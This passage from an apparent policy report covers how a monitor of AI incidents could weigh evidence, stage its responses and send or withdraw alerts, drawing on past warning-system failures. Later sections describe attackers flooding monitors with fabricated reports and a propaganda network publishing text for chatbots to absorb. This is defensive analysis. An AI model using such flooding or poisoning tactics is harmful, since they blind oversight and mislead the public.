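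The June alarm gives it some support. If the attack had been real and SAC had waited, it would have lost its bombers on the ground, so it had a strong reason to start their engines at the first sign of an attack. NORAD had no bombers to save and could report that its sensors had detected nothing.

Incentives can distort judgements about AI incidents in either direction. A developer that would lose customers by restricting its service has a reason to find the evidence weak, while a monitor that depends on publicity has a reason to find it strong. The cost-loss rule suggests that the monitor should estimate the probability of harm and leave the decision to the utilities, developers or officials who know the cost of acting and the loss it would prevent. The monitor still has to stay in close contact with them, since GPHIN's weak links to Canada's risk assessors show how a good signal can go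 unused.

### Which evidence about an AI incident is independent

One way to test whether two sources are independent is to ask what single mistake or forgery would make both wrong. A doctored screenshot could mislead both a newspaper and an analyst, but it could not change a utility's pressure readings.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Network data from internet providers | That a service failed, where and when | Why it failed |
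| The AI developer's logs | What agents on its service did, and for which customer | What happened on models that people run themselves |
| The victim's own records and staff | That the pumps stopped, and which account sent the command | Who or what was controlling the account |
| Laboratory results | Which microbe or malicious program is present | Whether AI helped anyone to make it |

Several other things can be mistaken for confirmation. Copied articles and a second language model's reading of them share the first report's mistakes. An official who repeats an unnamed contact's theory has not observed anything. An agent's explanation of why it stopped the pumps comes from the system under suspicion, and it may be wrong even if the agent did stop them. A company's denial is some evidence, and much stronger evidence if it includes details an outsider could check.

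An analyst also has to confirm that the event happened and, separately, that an AI system caused it. Missile crews could usually treat these as one problem, because a large volley from Soviet territory would leave little doubt about who had sent it. An AI agent, a burst pipe, a careless engineer or a human intruder could each stop a pump, so strong evidence of the harm may not show whether an AI system caused it.

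### Which steps to allow at each stage

For the example monitor, a staged procedure could look like this:

| Stage | Evidence needed | Who decides | Steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | A flag that the analyst cannot dismiss | The analyst on duty | Phone the utility, look at network data, ask the utility and the developer to save their logs |
| Assess | A first-hand source confirms that the pumps stopped, or nobody at the utility can be reached | A senior analyst with a water engineer | Call in staff, ask the developer to search its logs, tell other utilities to prepare for manual operation |
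| Act | Independent sources confirm the stoppage, and first-hand evidence shows that an AI system caused it | The utilities, the developer or the government | Disconnect the agent everywhere, restrict the service, warn the public |

Saving logs comes first because it takes little effort and becomes impossible once the system has overwritten them. At the assess stage, silence counts as a trigger because a serious incident might have cut off the people who could confirm it. At the act stage, the decision passes from the monitor to the people who would bear the burden of acting.

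Sometimes the harm could arrive before a second source can confirm the signal. Disconnecting one utility's agent is still reasonable then, as starting the engines was for SAC, because it leaves the other options open. Restricting a whole service is harder to reverse, because customers will have lost hours of use even if the developer switches it back on. Publicly blaming a company is harder still to reverse. A rule against sending public messages without first-hand evidence would also have stopped the missile alert that Hawaii sent by mistake in 2018.

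Each precaution should have an expiry time and a named person who can cancel it. Otherwise it may continue after the reason for it has gone, as happened with the Pacific command aircraft. The developer's engineers should also reproduce a suspected fault on an isolated copy of the agent, so that their test does not stop any more pumps.

Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers who dealt well with stray data in June 1980 could have handled a real attack that began while they were still looking for the fault. A monitor with one analyst on duty has the same weakness, because new flags go unread while the analyst is on the phone. It needs someone on call to take over reading flags whenever an incident reaches the assess stage.

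### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, a run of technology failures led many people to suspect AI. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) and *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, Fortune, 2026) report the official explanations.

| Failure | Date | Stated cause |
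|---|---|---|
| Microsoft email and office tools | 12 November | A software bug from July, extra traffic and reduced server capacity |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), nationwide halt to flights | 13 November | A flood of data that destabilised old air traffic equipment, root cause still under investigation |
| JPMorgan Chase banking | 16 November | A software bug |
| Apple's App Store and music service | 17 November | An internal update |
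| National Security Agency's classified network | 17 November | Scheduled maintenance |

Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, said on television that he believed "it's the SI", meaning superintelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. His source was a contact in the technology industry, whom he would not name, with a theory about programs that write and repair code faster than other systems can cope with. In the same interview, Mullin said he was 98% certain that there had been no cyberattack and called the incidents unrelated. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of AI companies, told Fortune that he shared the contact's intuition and doubted that anyone had fully investigated the failures. He may be right about the investigations, but neither man reported seeing a log or other record of an AI system causing a failure. Under the procedure above, their views therefore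 justify only putting questions to the companies.

Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) gives evidence of the Microsoft outage that is independent of Microsoft, using traffic records from many broadband providers. The records show email traffic collapsing from about 17:35 UTC on 12 November, so the outage happened on the 12th, not the 11th as Grantham-Philips and colleagues report. Of the 32 locations that went offline, half had lost more than half of their normal traffic within 14 minutes.

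Microsoft said that overloaded servers failed and pushed their traffic onto others, that Teams and its other office tools could switch to a different network path while email could not, and that waiting devices overwhelmed each server as it came back. The traffic data fit all of this. Traffic to Teams kept its normal daily pattern, and while the servers' responses to email requests fell about 73% below the expected level, connection attempts rose to as much as 68% above it. An invented account would have run a serious risk of contradicting these records. However, the records can't show what was wrong with the July code or who or what wrote it. Outsiders have only Microsoft's statement that the outage did not stem from "AI / agents".

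The example monitor would have moved the Microsoft outage to the assess stage within the hour, asked the main AI developers to search their logs for activity on the affected systems, and gone no further. The failures would not have counted as a pattern, because the companies and agencies gave different causes. A run of failures also looks more remarkable once people are watching for it. Trouble signing in to Marriott's website, which made the list on 17 November, would not normally make national news. The accurate entry in the monitor's file would have been "no evidence of AI involvement, FAA cause unknown", which is weaker than a finding that AI played no part.

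The National Security Agency's outage also had an indirect link to AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed it on security fixes for PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, and AI had helped find the flaws that made those fixes urgent. Under a definition that requires only that an AI system's output was "a necessary step", an outage like this could count as an AI incident if it cut off enough people, even though the AI did what its users wanted and the fix caused the damage. To exclude such cases, a definition has to require that the AI system's output or action caused the harm directly, or that someone used it to do harm.

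Official denials did not calm people much. Tangermann (2026), in *The Trump Administration Is Absolutely Flailing*, reported panic buying and rumours of a general blackout. Cooper (2026), in *Trump faces criticism as allies press the White House for answers*, described allies of the president accusing the government of lying. A week after the banking failure, an anonymous source told the Associated Press about a real cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system. It was not clear who was responsible. An analyst who had dismissed every technology story that month as panic would have dismissed this one too.

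## Issuing and withdrawing alerts without losing the recipients

The example monitor's staged procedure ends with messages to people outside it. Whether they keep acting on these messages depends partly on how often the monitor has been wrong and what they were told afterwards. It also depends on someone having the authority to send the messages, and a lack of that authority was the main problem at GPHIN, the Canadian network, for almost two years.

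### Who may send an alert

A GPHIN alert is an email with one news article about an event outside Canada and a note on how far to trust the source. Analysts decided when to send one until the autumn of 2018, when the decision moved to senior managers, according to CTV News' *Key fixes needed to Canada's early-warning system before next pandemic*. The yearly totals below come from the GPHIN Independent Review Panel's *Interim report for the review of the Global Public Health Intelligence Network* (2021) and from an audit by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2021).

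| Year | Alerts sent |
|---|---|
| 2009, the H1N1 influenza pandemic | 887 |
| 2013, the H7N9 bird flu outbreak | 198 |
| 2015 to 2018 | 21 to 61 a year |
| 2019 | 1, in May |
| 2020 | 2, in August and November |

Even if GPHIN's normal rate had been only 21 alerts a year, a year with a single alert would practically never happen by chance.

Officials told the auditors they had wanted to ensure proper awareness of emerging issues. The review panel heard other reasons. Some senior leaders worried that readers would take an alert as the Canadian government's official position on another country's outbreak, and a few people thought some alerts had been premature or unnecessary. Some managers directly in charge of GPHIN could not describe what alerts were for or who received them. The panel found no written record of who had ordered the change or why.

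The panel also received examples of alerts that analysts proposed but managers did not send. In one case, new information contradicted the report while the alert awaited approval. In another, the local health authorities had already reported the event. Both decisions look reasonable. In a third case, a director general stopped the alert and gave no reason. Analysts who expect refusals may stop making proposals, and the yearly total can't show whether managers were rejecting weak alerts or discouraging good ones. An organisation has to log every proposal and the reason for every refusal to tell the two apart.

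Nobody told the subscribers about the change. A health official abroad who was used to a few alerts a month could easily have taken their absence as good news.

GPHIN did not write down its procedure for approving alerts until the autumn of 2020. In its final report for the Public Health Agency of Canada, the panel suggested that GPHIN's manager, rather than a director, might be senior enough to approve them.

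An organization that monitors AI would face similar pressure, because an alert about an AI agent usually points at a company. A government monitor might worry about diplomatic or trade relations, and a charity about being sued. These concerns are legitimate, but they have nothing to do with whether the danger is real. The person who approves alerts should therefore be on duty and compare the evidence with written criteria. It would also help to set a deadline, such as 15 minutes, after which an unanswered request passes to a named deputy.

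### What GPHIN did with the first news of COVID-19

On 30 December 2019, GPHIN, ProMED and the commercial system BlueDot all found news of a pneumonia outbreak in Wuhan. GPHIN's analysts later searched the previous months of data and concluded that nothing available to them would have produced an earlier signal. They were judging their own work, but the other two systems' matching dates support their conclusion. All three relied heavily on public reports, so the timing of those reports probably limited how early they could detect the outbreak, and faster software would not have helped much.

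GPHIN does not assess risk, so it reported the news without a danger rating in its Daily Report on 31 December and in a special report on 1 January. The agency's president and Canada's chief public health officer acted on the special report that morning, and the provinces' chief medical officers heard the next day.

GPHIN never sent an alert about the outbreak. Officials told the auditors that an alert was unnecessary because other international sources had already shared the news, and that the analysts had not proposed one. The auditor general disagreed, saying in testimony published by openparliament.ca that the agency's own criteria would have required an alert.

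An alert would probably have changed little within Canada, since officials were already acting. But more than half of alert recipients were abroad and did not get the Daily Report, so GPHIN sent them nothing directly. They may well have heard from ProMED or someone else, but if every system withheld alerts because others had already issued them, some recipients would get no warning.

As far as the record shows, the agency's risk ratings slowed Canada's response more than the missing alert did. The agency prepared five rapid risk assessments between January and mid-March, and the first four rated the virus's impact as low. The assessment method described the risk at that moment and was meant to trigger a fuller assessment of how the outbreak might develop, which the agency did not carry out. The rating rose to high on 16 March, when Canada had 401 confirmed cases. A "low" rating may be accurate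 for this week but badly wrong for the next three months, so an alert has to include the period its probability covers.

### Do false alarms make people stop responding?

Managers who hold back alerts often fear "crying wolf", the idea that people who have heard false alarms will ignore a real one. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz wrote a book on it in 1984. The UCL Warning Research Centre's briefing note *False alarms and near misses* (2023), which cites the book, says that warnings for hazards with a high false alarm ratio become less effective at prompting people to act over time. In the town of Carnation, where a warning siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake, a resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. Even if she eventually left, she would have less time to get away.

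The strongest evidence that false alarms affect the public comes from deaths and injuries. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. Where the local ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, after controlling for factors such as the tornado's strength and the length of the warning. They estimate that a fall in the national ratio over those years cut deaths by 4% to 11%.

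These are large effects, but Simmons and Sutter did not observe anyone ignoring a warning. Tornadoes that are hard to see on radar, for instance, might lead forecasters to issue more false alarms and also kill more people, and statistical controls may not remove all such confounding factors.

American forecasters have since raised their threshold for tornado warnings. They now miss more tornadoes and give shorter notice, according to *The Christian Science Monitor*'s *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons sees merit in the change in that article. But his paper with Sutter found that false alarms and lead time affected casualties by about the same amount, which suggested that the weather service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms for longer lead time, or the reverse.

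Surveys give mixed results. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and matched their answers to their counties' warning records. Neither a county's actual false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people had taken protective action. People generally overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act.

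The survey may have had too little variation in false alarm ratios to find an effect, though. The average ratio in the respondents' counties was about 88%, and about 30% of respondents lived where every warning in five years had been false. The survey also relied on people's memories of what they had done, and it could not include people killed by tornadoes.

Lim and colleagues review other studies, which have mixed results. In a survey of 804 people by Trainor et al. (2015), a county's actual false alarm ratio predicted protective action but not what people believed the ratio to be. Ripberger et al. (2015) found that false alarms and missed tornadoes both lowered trust in the weather service and people's intention to respond. A manager who withholds alerts to protect trust can therefore still lose it when an event occurs without an alert.

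### What a stated probability does

Experiments can separate these effects more cleanly. In the experiment behind *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), students played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt before a frost cost $5,000, so by the cost-loss rule salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. A computer aid recommended whether to salt, and the researchers varied how cautious it was. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) reports the full results for the 354 students in the analysis.

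| Aid recommended salt at a frost chance of | Recommendations in 60 nights | False alarms | Frosts missed, out of 18 | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% or more | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% or more | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% or more | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Compliance here compares the students with others who received no advice, so 1.00 means the advice made no difference to what they did. Trust rose as false alarms fell, as the cry-wolf idea predicts, and compliance rose with it only up to a point. Students trusted the aid most when it recommended salt least often, but it then missed 11 of 18 frosts and they no longer followed its advice.

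Lowering the threshold from 30% to 10% added 20 false alarms and cut compliance by about a tenth, or roughly half a percent for each false alarm. The earlier cost-loss example assumed a drop of one percentage point for each false alarm, which kept the threshold for acting at 0.1% or more. A drop half that size would lower this minimum to 0.05%. Even this may overstate fatigue, because the most cautious aid recommended salting on nights when it wasn't worth the money, so ignoring the aid on those nights was sensible.

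Some of the students also saw the probability of frost. With the aid's threshold at 20%, seeing the probability raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and lowered the expected cost by about $59 a night, which closed nearly half of the gap between the students and someone who always followed the advice. Reducing false alarms by raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to compliance, trust or cost. A monitor's operator can start stating probabilities at once, whereas raising the threshold means missing more events.

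The participants were students who could win only a few dollars, and they went through 60 simulated nights in one sitting. The false alarm ratios also ranged only from 53% to 68%. The result is a good reason to state probabilities, but it is weak evidence about people who receive one alert a month for years.

### Why operators are a different case

*Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* (Fowlkes, 2018) reports that the weather service sent more than 33,000 alerts to mobile phones in about five years. Spread evenly over some 3,100 counties, that is about two a year per county. *Crying wolf, alarm safety and management in paediatrics* (Cole, Roderick and Cheema, 2024) reports that one child's hospital monitors can produce dozens of alerts in a day. A nurse with several patients may therefore hear a hundred or more. Each hospital alert interrupts other work, and the next usually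 arrives before anyone has time to explain the last.

Alarm fatigue, the slower or weaker response of people who have received many alerts that came to nothing, is therefore a more obvious danger for operators than for the public. Good measurements of it are hard to find. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of computer alerts for doctors. Only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts. Most reported the number of alerts or the share that doctors overrode, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

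A high override rate can mean that doctors are tired of alerts or that the alerts are bad. Ray and colleagues discuss a study in which doctors wrongly dismissed warnings about drug interactions more often than other warnings, although these weren't the type they dismissed most often overall. Fatigue should have affected every type about equally, so the doctors may have underestimated this particular danger, or the warnings may have explained it poorly. Sending fewer of these warnings would have fixed neither problem and could have hidden a dangerous interaction. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a large and lasting fall, from an established baseline, in the share of alerts that people respond to appropriately.

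Evidence on cybersecurity is thinner still. Chiantera (2026) reviewed 17 studies of security warnings and how people learn from them. The studies mostly measured immediate reactions, such as clicks, and none followed people over time, which is necessary to measure fatigue. The best-known claim about operators is still Axelsson's inference from industrial plants.

The example monitor has both kinds of reader. Its analysts are in the nurse's position, seeing 100 flags a day that are nearly all false. The outside utilities should receive only a few alerts a year, like a county with tornado warnings. Cutting the number of flags matters most for the analysts, but for the utilities, what each alert says and what follows it matter more, because a recipient who has had only two alerts will probably remember how each one ended.

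### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones and television stations across the state. The message told people to take shelter at once and added "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". The agency had meant to run an internal exercise. *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018) describes what went wrong, drawing on the investigation by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and phone networks.

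The recording that started the exercise contained the word "exercise" three times, but also a statement that it was not a drill. The employee who sent the alert later said he had believed it was real. The outgoing and incoming shift supervisors had misunderstood each other about who would run the test, so nobody was supervising it. The software let one person send a live missile alert. Most broadcasters and all four national phone companies passed it on within seconds, and the system gave them no discretion to question it.

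The agency realised its mistake almost immediately, and the correction then took far longer than the alert had:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The false alert goes out |
| 8:09 | The agency tells the governor that it was false |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on Twitter and Facebook |
| 8:24 | The governor shares it, having not known his Twitter password |
| 8:45 | A correction goes out through the alert system |

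During Hawaii's false missile alert, people who did not look at social media could have believed for 38 minutes that a missile was coming, although the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency knew for 36 of those minutes that the alert was false (MPR News, 2018). Many calls to the emergency number failed to connect, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*. The staff's checklist had no step for correcting a false alert. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* concludes that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay in correcting it.

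The FCC recommended that two people approve any alert to a large share of the public, and that corrections go out over the same systems as the mistake. Hawaii adopted the first rule within weeks. An extra approval almost stopped GPHIN's alerts altogether, but the delay depends on who gives the approval. A second officer in the same room can notice within 30 seconds that everyone else thinks it is a drill, while a senior manager elsewhere may take hours and may be weighing other interests. GPHIN also had less need for a second approval, because its alerts went to fewer than 1,000 professionals who could check the article for themselves.

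As in Hawaii, GPHIN's corrections reached fewer people than its alerts. If an alert turned out to be false, the Daily Report would probably cover that, but only Canadian officials received the report. Subscribers abroad had to search GPHIN's database or find out somewhere else.

Fowlkes, who led the FCC bureau that investigated, told Congress that the false alert had damaged the credibility of emergency messages. That is plausible, but she offered no measurements. Hawaii's residents still filled the roads when the tsunami sirens sounded in July 2025, seven years later. A single dramatic error may do less lasting harm than repeated small ones, or people may judge tsunami sirens separately from missile alerts.

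### An alert procedure for the example monitor

Three checks with a shared mistake leave the example monitor with about 7 true alerts and 184 false ones a year. Suppose its analysts then phone the organisations involved and rule out 95% of the false alerts without losing any true ones. The monitor would send about 16 alerts a year, and about 7 of them would concern real precursors.

If each utility can properly examine 12 alerts a year, 16 exceeds its alert budget. The easiest way to reduce the number is to send each alert only to the utilities that run the AI system in question. If half of them run it on average, each utility receives about eight. The FCC made a similar choice for phone alerts when it required carriers to reach no more than a tenth of a mile beyond the affected area, partly so that fewer people would turn alerts off.

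The alert budget should count only new events, and updates on the same event can go out as amendments to the first alert. GPHIN sent 887 alerts in 2009, mostly about one pandemic, and would have reached a fixed yearly cap early in the crisis. The budget sets the normal threshold for alerting, but the officer on duty should be able to exceed the budget for a strong signal, and should write down why.

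An alert about the water utility might look like this:

| Part of the alert | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | Pumps stopped at one water utility at 02:10 today |
| Evidence level | Stoppage: first-hand, from the control room. Cause: unconfirmed |
| Probability | 40% that an AI agent stopped the pumps, and 2% that the same fault stops yours before this alert expires |
| Advice | Prepare to run pumps by hand, and consider disconnecting the agent |
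| Expiry | 18:00 tomorrow, unless renewed |
| Contact | The duty officer, who can amend or withdraw the alert |

The evidence level and the probability measure different things. The utility's own staff may have confirmed the stoppage, which makes that part of the alert nearly certain, even though the risk to anyone else is small.

Each utility can compare the 2% probability with its own cost-loss threshold. A utility that can run its pumps by hand for $5,000 has a threshold of 0.25%, so it should disconnect the agent. One that has no spare staff and would pay $50,000 has a threshold of 2.5%, so it could reasonably wait for the next message. An alert that only told utilities to disconnect would have been wrong for the second utility, and its staff would have remembered the expense if nothing happened.

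Stating probabilities also gives recipients a fair way to judge the monitor. If it sends ten alerts that each put the chance of AI involvement at 40%, about six should prove false. If all ten do, 40% is probably too high, because an accurate 40% would produce that result only 0.6% of the time.

Many more alerts count as false if they are judged by whether harm follows. If one real precursor in 20 would lead to a serious loss, the 16 alerts a year would precede such a loss about once in three years, even if nobody acted on them. A utility that judged alerts this way would call 98% of them false. That false alarm ratio is higher than the one in the tornado counties that Lim and colleagues studied and far outside the range that LeClerc tested, so nobody knows how people would respond to it. The monitor should explain this to recipients when they sign up.

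When an alert reaches its expiry time, the monitor should send a closing message that says whether the question was settled. Otherwise some recipients will read the silence as an all-clear and others will keep running pumps by hand.

Staff should write a withdrawal template in advance and send each withdrawal to everyone who received the alert, through the same channels. The officer on duty should be able to send it with one colleague's agreement, and the monitor should record the time between the first doubt about the alert and its withdrawal. Other systems will also have copied the alert. About a fifth of the input to EIOS, the WHO-led platform, comes from GPHIN, so an error from GPHIN can remain in EIOS after GPHIN has corrected it. If the withdrawal carries the alert's reference number, software in other systems can find and remove the copies.

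The monitor should also publish a reason for each false alarm. People in the survey by Trainor et al. had very different ideas of what a false alarm was. Some counted any weather that differed from the forecast, and others thought the term meant a siren malfunction. The monitor should say whether the event never happened, happened without AI, or was smaller than the analysts had feared. An alert that led utilities to prevent the harm is a success, and the monitor should say so if it has evidence.

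Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) gives an example of such an explanation. During one storm, a buoy recorded a wave of about 10 metres, but flooding on land also depended on the tide and the shape of the coast, so neighbouring places could be affected very differently. The UCL Warning Research Centre also advises openness to limit scepticism, though its note includes no estimate of the benefit.

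The monitor can then measure fatigue in the way Ray and colleagues propose. If 100 utilities receive each alert, four alerts in a quarter produce 400 observations. Suppose 80% of utilities normally check their agent within an hour. A fall to 70% would be five times the sampling error, but a single alert sent on a Sunday night could cause it, so the monitor should wait until the fall has lasted for several alerts before drawing a conclusion. It should exclude utilities that don't run the agent, because doing nothing is the right response for them. If responses fall for only one type of alert, the monitor should rewrite that type before it reduces the number of alerts of every type.

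## Handling fabricated reports and deliberate flooding

The calculations so far assume that false reports come from mistakes, jokes and exaggeration, which would exist even without a monitor. But people who plant false reports deliberately can watch how a warning system responds and adjust.

### Why the false positive rate stops being fixed

The example monitor's 1% false positive rate is an average over ordinary stories. A forger writes stories to trigger the monitor, and can try again when one fails. The monitor might therefore flag half of the planted stories while flagging only 1% of the ordinary ones.

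Fabricated reports lower the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. Suppose a screenshot of an AI agent switching off a utility's pumps appears on 90% of days when an agent has really done so, and on 1% of other days. Seeing one multiplies the odds of a real event by 90. If a forger posts a convincing one every day, the screenshots appear whether or not an agent has acted, so the ratio falls to 1 and seeing one gives the analyst no information.

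Better software helps less against fabricated reports than against ordinary false alarms. If the designers cut the false positive rate on ordinary clusters from 1% to 0.1%, ordinary false flags fall from 100 a day to 10. But forgers whose reports stop getting through have a reason to write more convincing ones, so flags from fabricated reports may soon return to their old level. The improvement against forgers lasts only if convincing fakes become too difficult or expensive to make.

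Two more independent checks of the same text would in theory cut the example monitor's false flags 10,000-fold, but a forger can write one story that passes all three checks. A phone call to the utility still helps, because the forger would also have to fool the control room staff.

### Four things an attacker may want

| Aim | What the attacker gains | What the monitor's staff would notice |
|---|---|---|
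| Trigger a false alert | Utilities disconnect their agents, or a company loses customers | A hoax among the alerts |
| Swamp the analysts | Real flags go unread | A growing backlog |
| Discredit the system | Recipients ignore the next alert | Fewer responses, or public ridicule |
| Hide a real event | Nobody is warned | Possibly nothing |

A single campaign against a warning system can serve several aims, since a false alert also damages trust and a backlog of reports also hides real events. Recording the aims separately helps because they need different responses. For example, requiring a second approval before each alert would stop many hoaxes but make a backlog worse.

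An attacker can discredit a warning system without fooling it. Cardiff University's *Facing the Truth* describes War on Fakes, a Russian website that appeared the day before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. It looks like a Western fact-checker but spreads propaganda and casts doubt on genuine information. Someone could discredit a monitor in the same way by publishing false "corrections" of its true alerts.

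### A thousand planted clusters a day

If someone plants 1,000 false clusters a day in the example monitor's sources and half pass the first filter, analysts receive 600 flags a day instead of the usual 100. At five minutes each, their daily reading rises from about 8 hours to 50.

With one analyst on duty around the clock, a team can read 288 flags a day. If the analysts chose flags at random, they would read 48% of them. The share of real precursors both flagged by the software and read by an analyst would then fall from 90% to about 43%, but a test of the software alone would still show 90%.

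The forger would need 1,000 different stories, because the monitor merges copies of one story into a single cluster. Producing that many used to require many writers, but one person with a language model can now do it. If an analyst's time costs $60 an hour, reading the 500 planted flags costs the monitor $2,500 a day, and writing the stories probably costs far less.

Raising the threshold for a flag in response to fabricated reports could remove a true report before it removes the fakes. Forgers design their stories to look like precursors, while a genuine first report may be two vague sentences from a local paper.

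### Fake pictures that people acted on

On 22 May 2023 a fake picture of smoke rising near the Pentagon spread from a Facebook account to Twitter, where accounts with large followings shared it, including the Russian state network RT, the financial site ZeroHedge and a paid account called Bloomberg Feed, which had no connection to Bloomberg News. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell about 0.3% just after 10 a.m., according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023). The dip lasted about ten minutes, according to The Star's *Fake image of a Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral* (2023). Many observers suspected the picture was AI-generated, but its origin was unclear.

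Nick Waters, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, noticed that a fence in the picture merged into the crowd barriers and that nobody else had posted photographs, videos or eyewitness accounts. The lack of other witnesses was strong evidence of a fake because the event was supposed to have happened near Washington on a working morning. It would be much weaker evidence if the reported event were at a pumping station at night.

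The OECD's automated monitor later filed the episode as *AI-Generated Fake Pentagon Explosion Image Triggers Stock Market Crash* (2023). The market dipped only 0.3%, so software that correctly identifies a hoax can still exaggerate its effects.

In December 2025, after a magnitude 3.3 earthquake in northwest England, a hoax picture that seemed to show serious damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster spread on social media. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it, and 32 services were late, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). In a written answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), Lord Hendy, a transport minister, said Network Rail had treated the picture like any unconfirmed report, such as a call from a member of the public. He described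 staff restricting trains while they checked cameras, drivers' reports and structural sensors.

Stopping the trains looks like the right decision under the cost-loss rule. If stopping them cost $200,000 and a train on a collapsing bridge would cost $200 million, a 0.1% chance of real damage would justify it. But a low threshold also makes it easy for a hoaxer to stop the trains. One fake picture a week would cost more than $10 million a year, and if staff responded by ignoring pictures, they might ignore a real one. A better response is to make checking quicker, for example with a camera on the bridge that shows its condition in two minutes.

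The bridge picture also shows that article counts are a poor measure of evidence. The OECD monitor's entry, *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* (2025), lists eleven articles about this one picture, five of them in Romanian. The BBC's story appears twice under the same headline, on the BBC's site and on Yahoo. The software classed the Yahoo copy as an AI incident and the BBC copy as background information.

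### How curl's reporting system filled up

curl is a free program for transferring data that runs on perhaps 30 billion devices and other installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has described the growing load of security reports in blog posts including *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), *The pressure* and *curl on OSS-Scanner*. From 2019 the project paid people who found security flaws. It confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. For years more than 15% of reports were real. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as more people submitted reports that chatbots had written about flaws that did not exist.

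Each report took three or four members of the seven-person security team 30 minutes to three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report, so at a PPV of 5% the team spent 30 to 240 person-hours for every real vulnerability.

Most of these reporters seem to have wanted money or believed they were helping, so this was not an attack. But an attacker could take up the team's time in the same way, and the defences that failed here would also have failed against an attacker. Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it, according to LWN, a technology news site. Banned users could open new accounts. Public ridicule helped, but not enough. The project stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026, and Stenberg wrote soon afterwards that the flow of reports had fallen substantially.

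By April the volume had doubled again, but the share of real vulnerabilities was back at about 15%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of Stenberg's posts. AI tools had improved, and invented reports had almost disappeared. The team now received more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, and was under more pressure. In November Anthropic's scanning service sent 45 reports in one email. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs.

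A monitor of AI incidents could go through the same two phases. A filter that removes fakes would not help with hundreds of accurate reports of minor incidents, which analysts would have to sort by severity. Since 26 October 2026, curl has taken reports of low and medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them, and reserved its private channel for the most serious. Over 90% of earlier submissions would have qualified for the public route. The drawback is that criminals can read about minor flaws before users have the fix.

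### Text published for machines to absorb

Some groups publish text in bulk, apparently more for software to read than for people. The best known is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that look independent but repost Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. That is about 9,800 a day, nearly as many as the example monitor takes in, although merging duplicates would leave far fewer clusters. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, concluded that the network aimed to influence chatbots rather than persuade readers directly (reported in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025)).

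More such text may be coming. Leaked documents from a sanctioned Russian company include a plan for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, according to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation.

Researchers disagree about how much of this reaches chatbot users:

| Study | What the researchers asked | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
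|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Questions about claims from the Pravda network | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 13 questions, 416 answers from four chatbots | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 3,000 answers from five models about one sanctioned outlet's claims | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Questions that mainstream media had barely covered | About 70% |

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticises NewsGuard for counting as errors some answers that identified a claim as disinformation. It attributes the remaining errors to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. In *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) tested five models on questions generated automatically from documented propaganda and news. They found much lower rates of propaganda than earlier small studies had suggested, especially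 for ordinary questions about Ukraine. In the Demos figures reported in InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), 52% of answers directly rebutted the claims.

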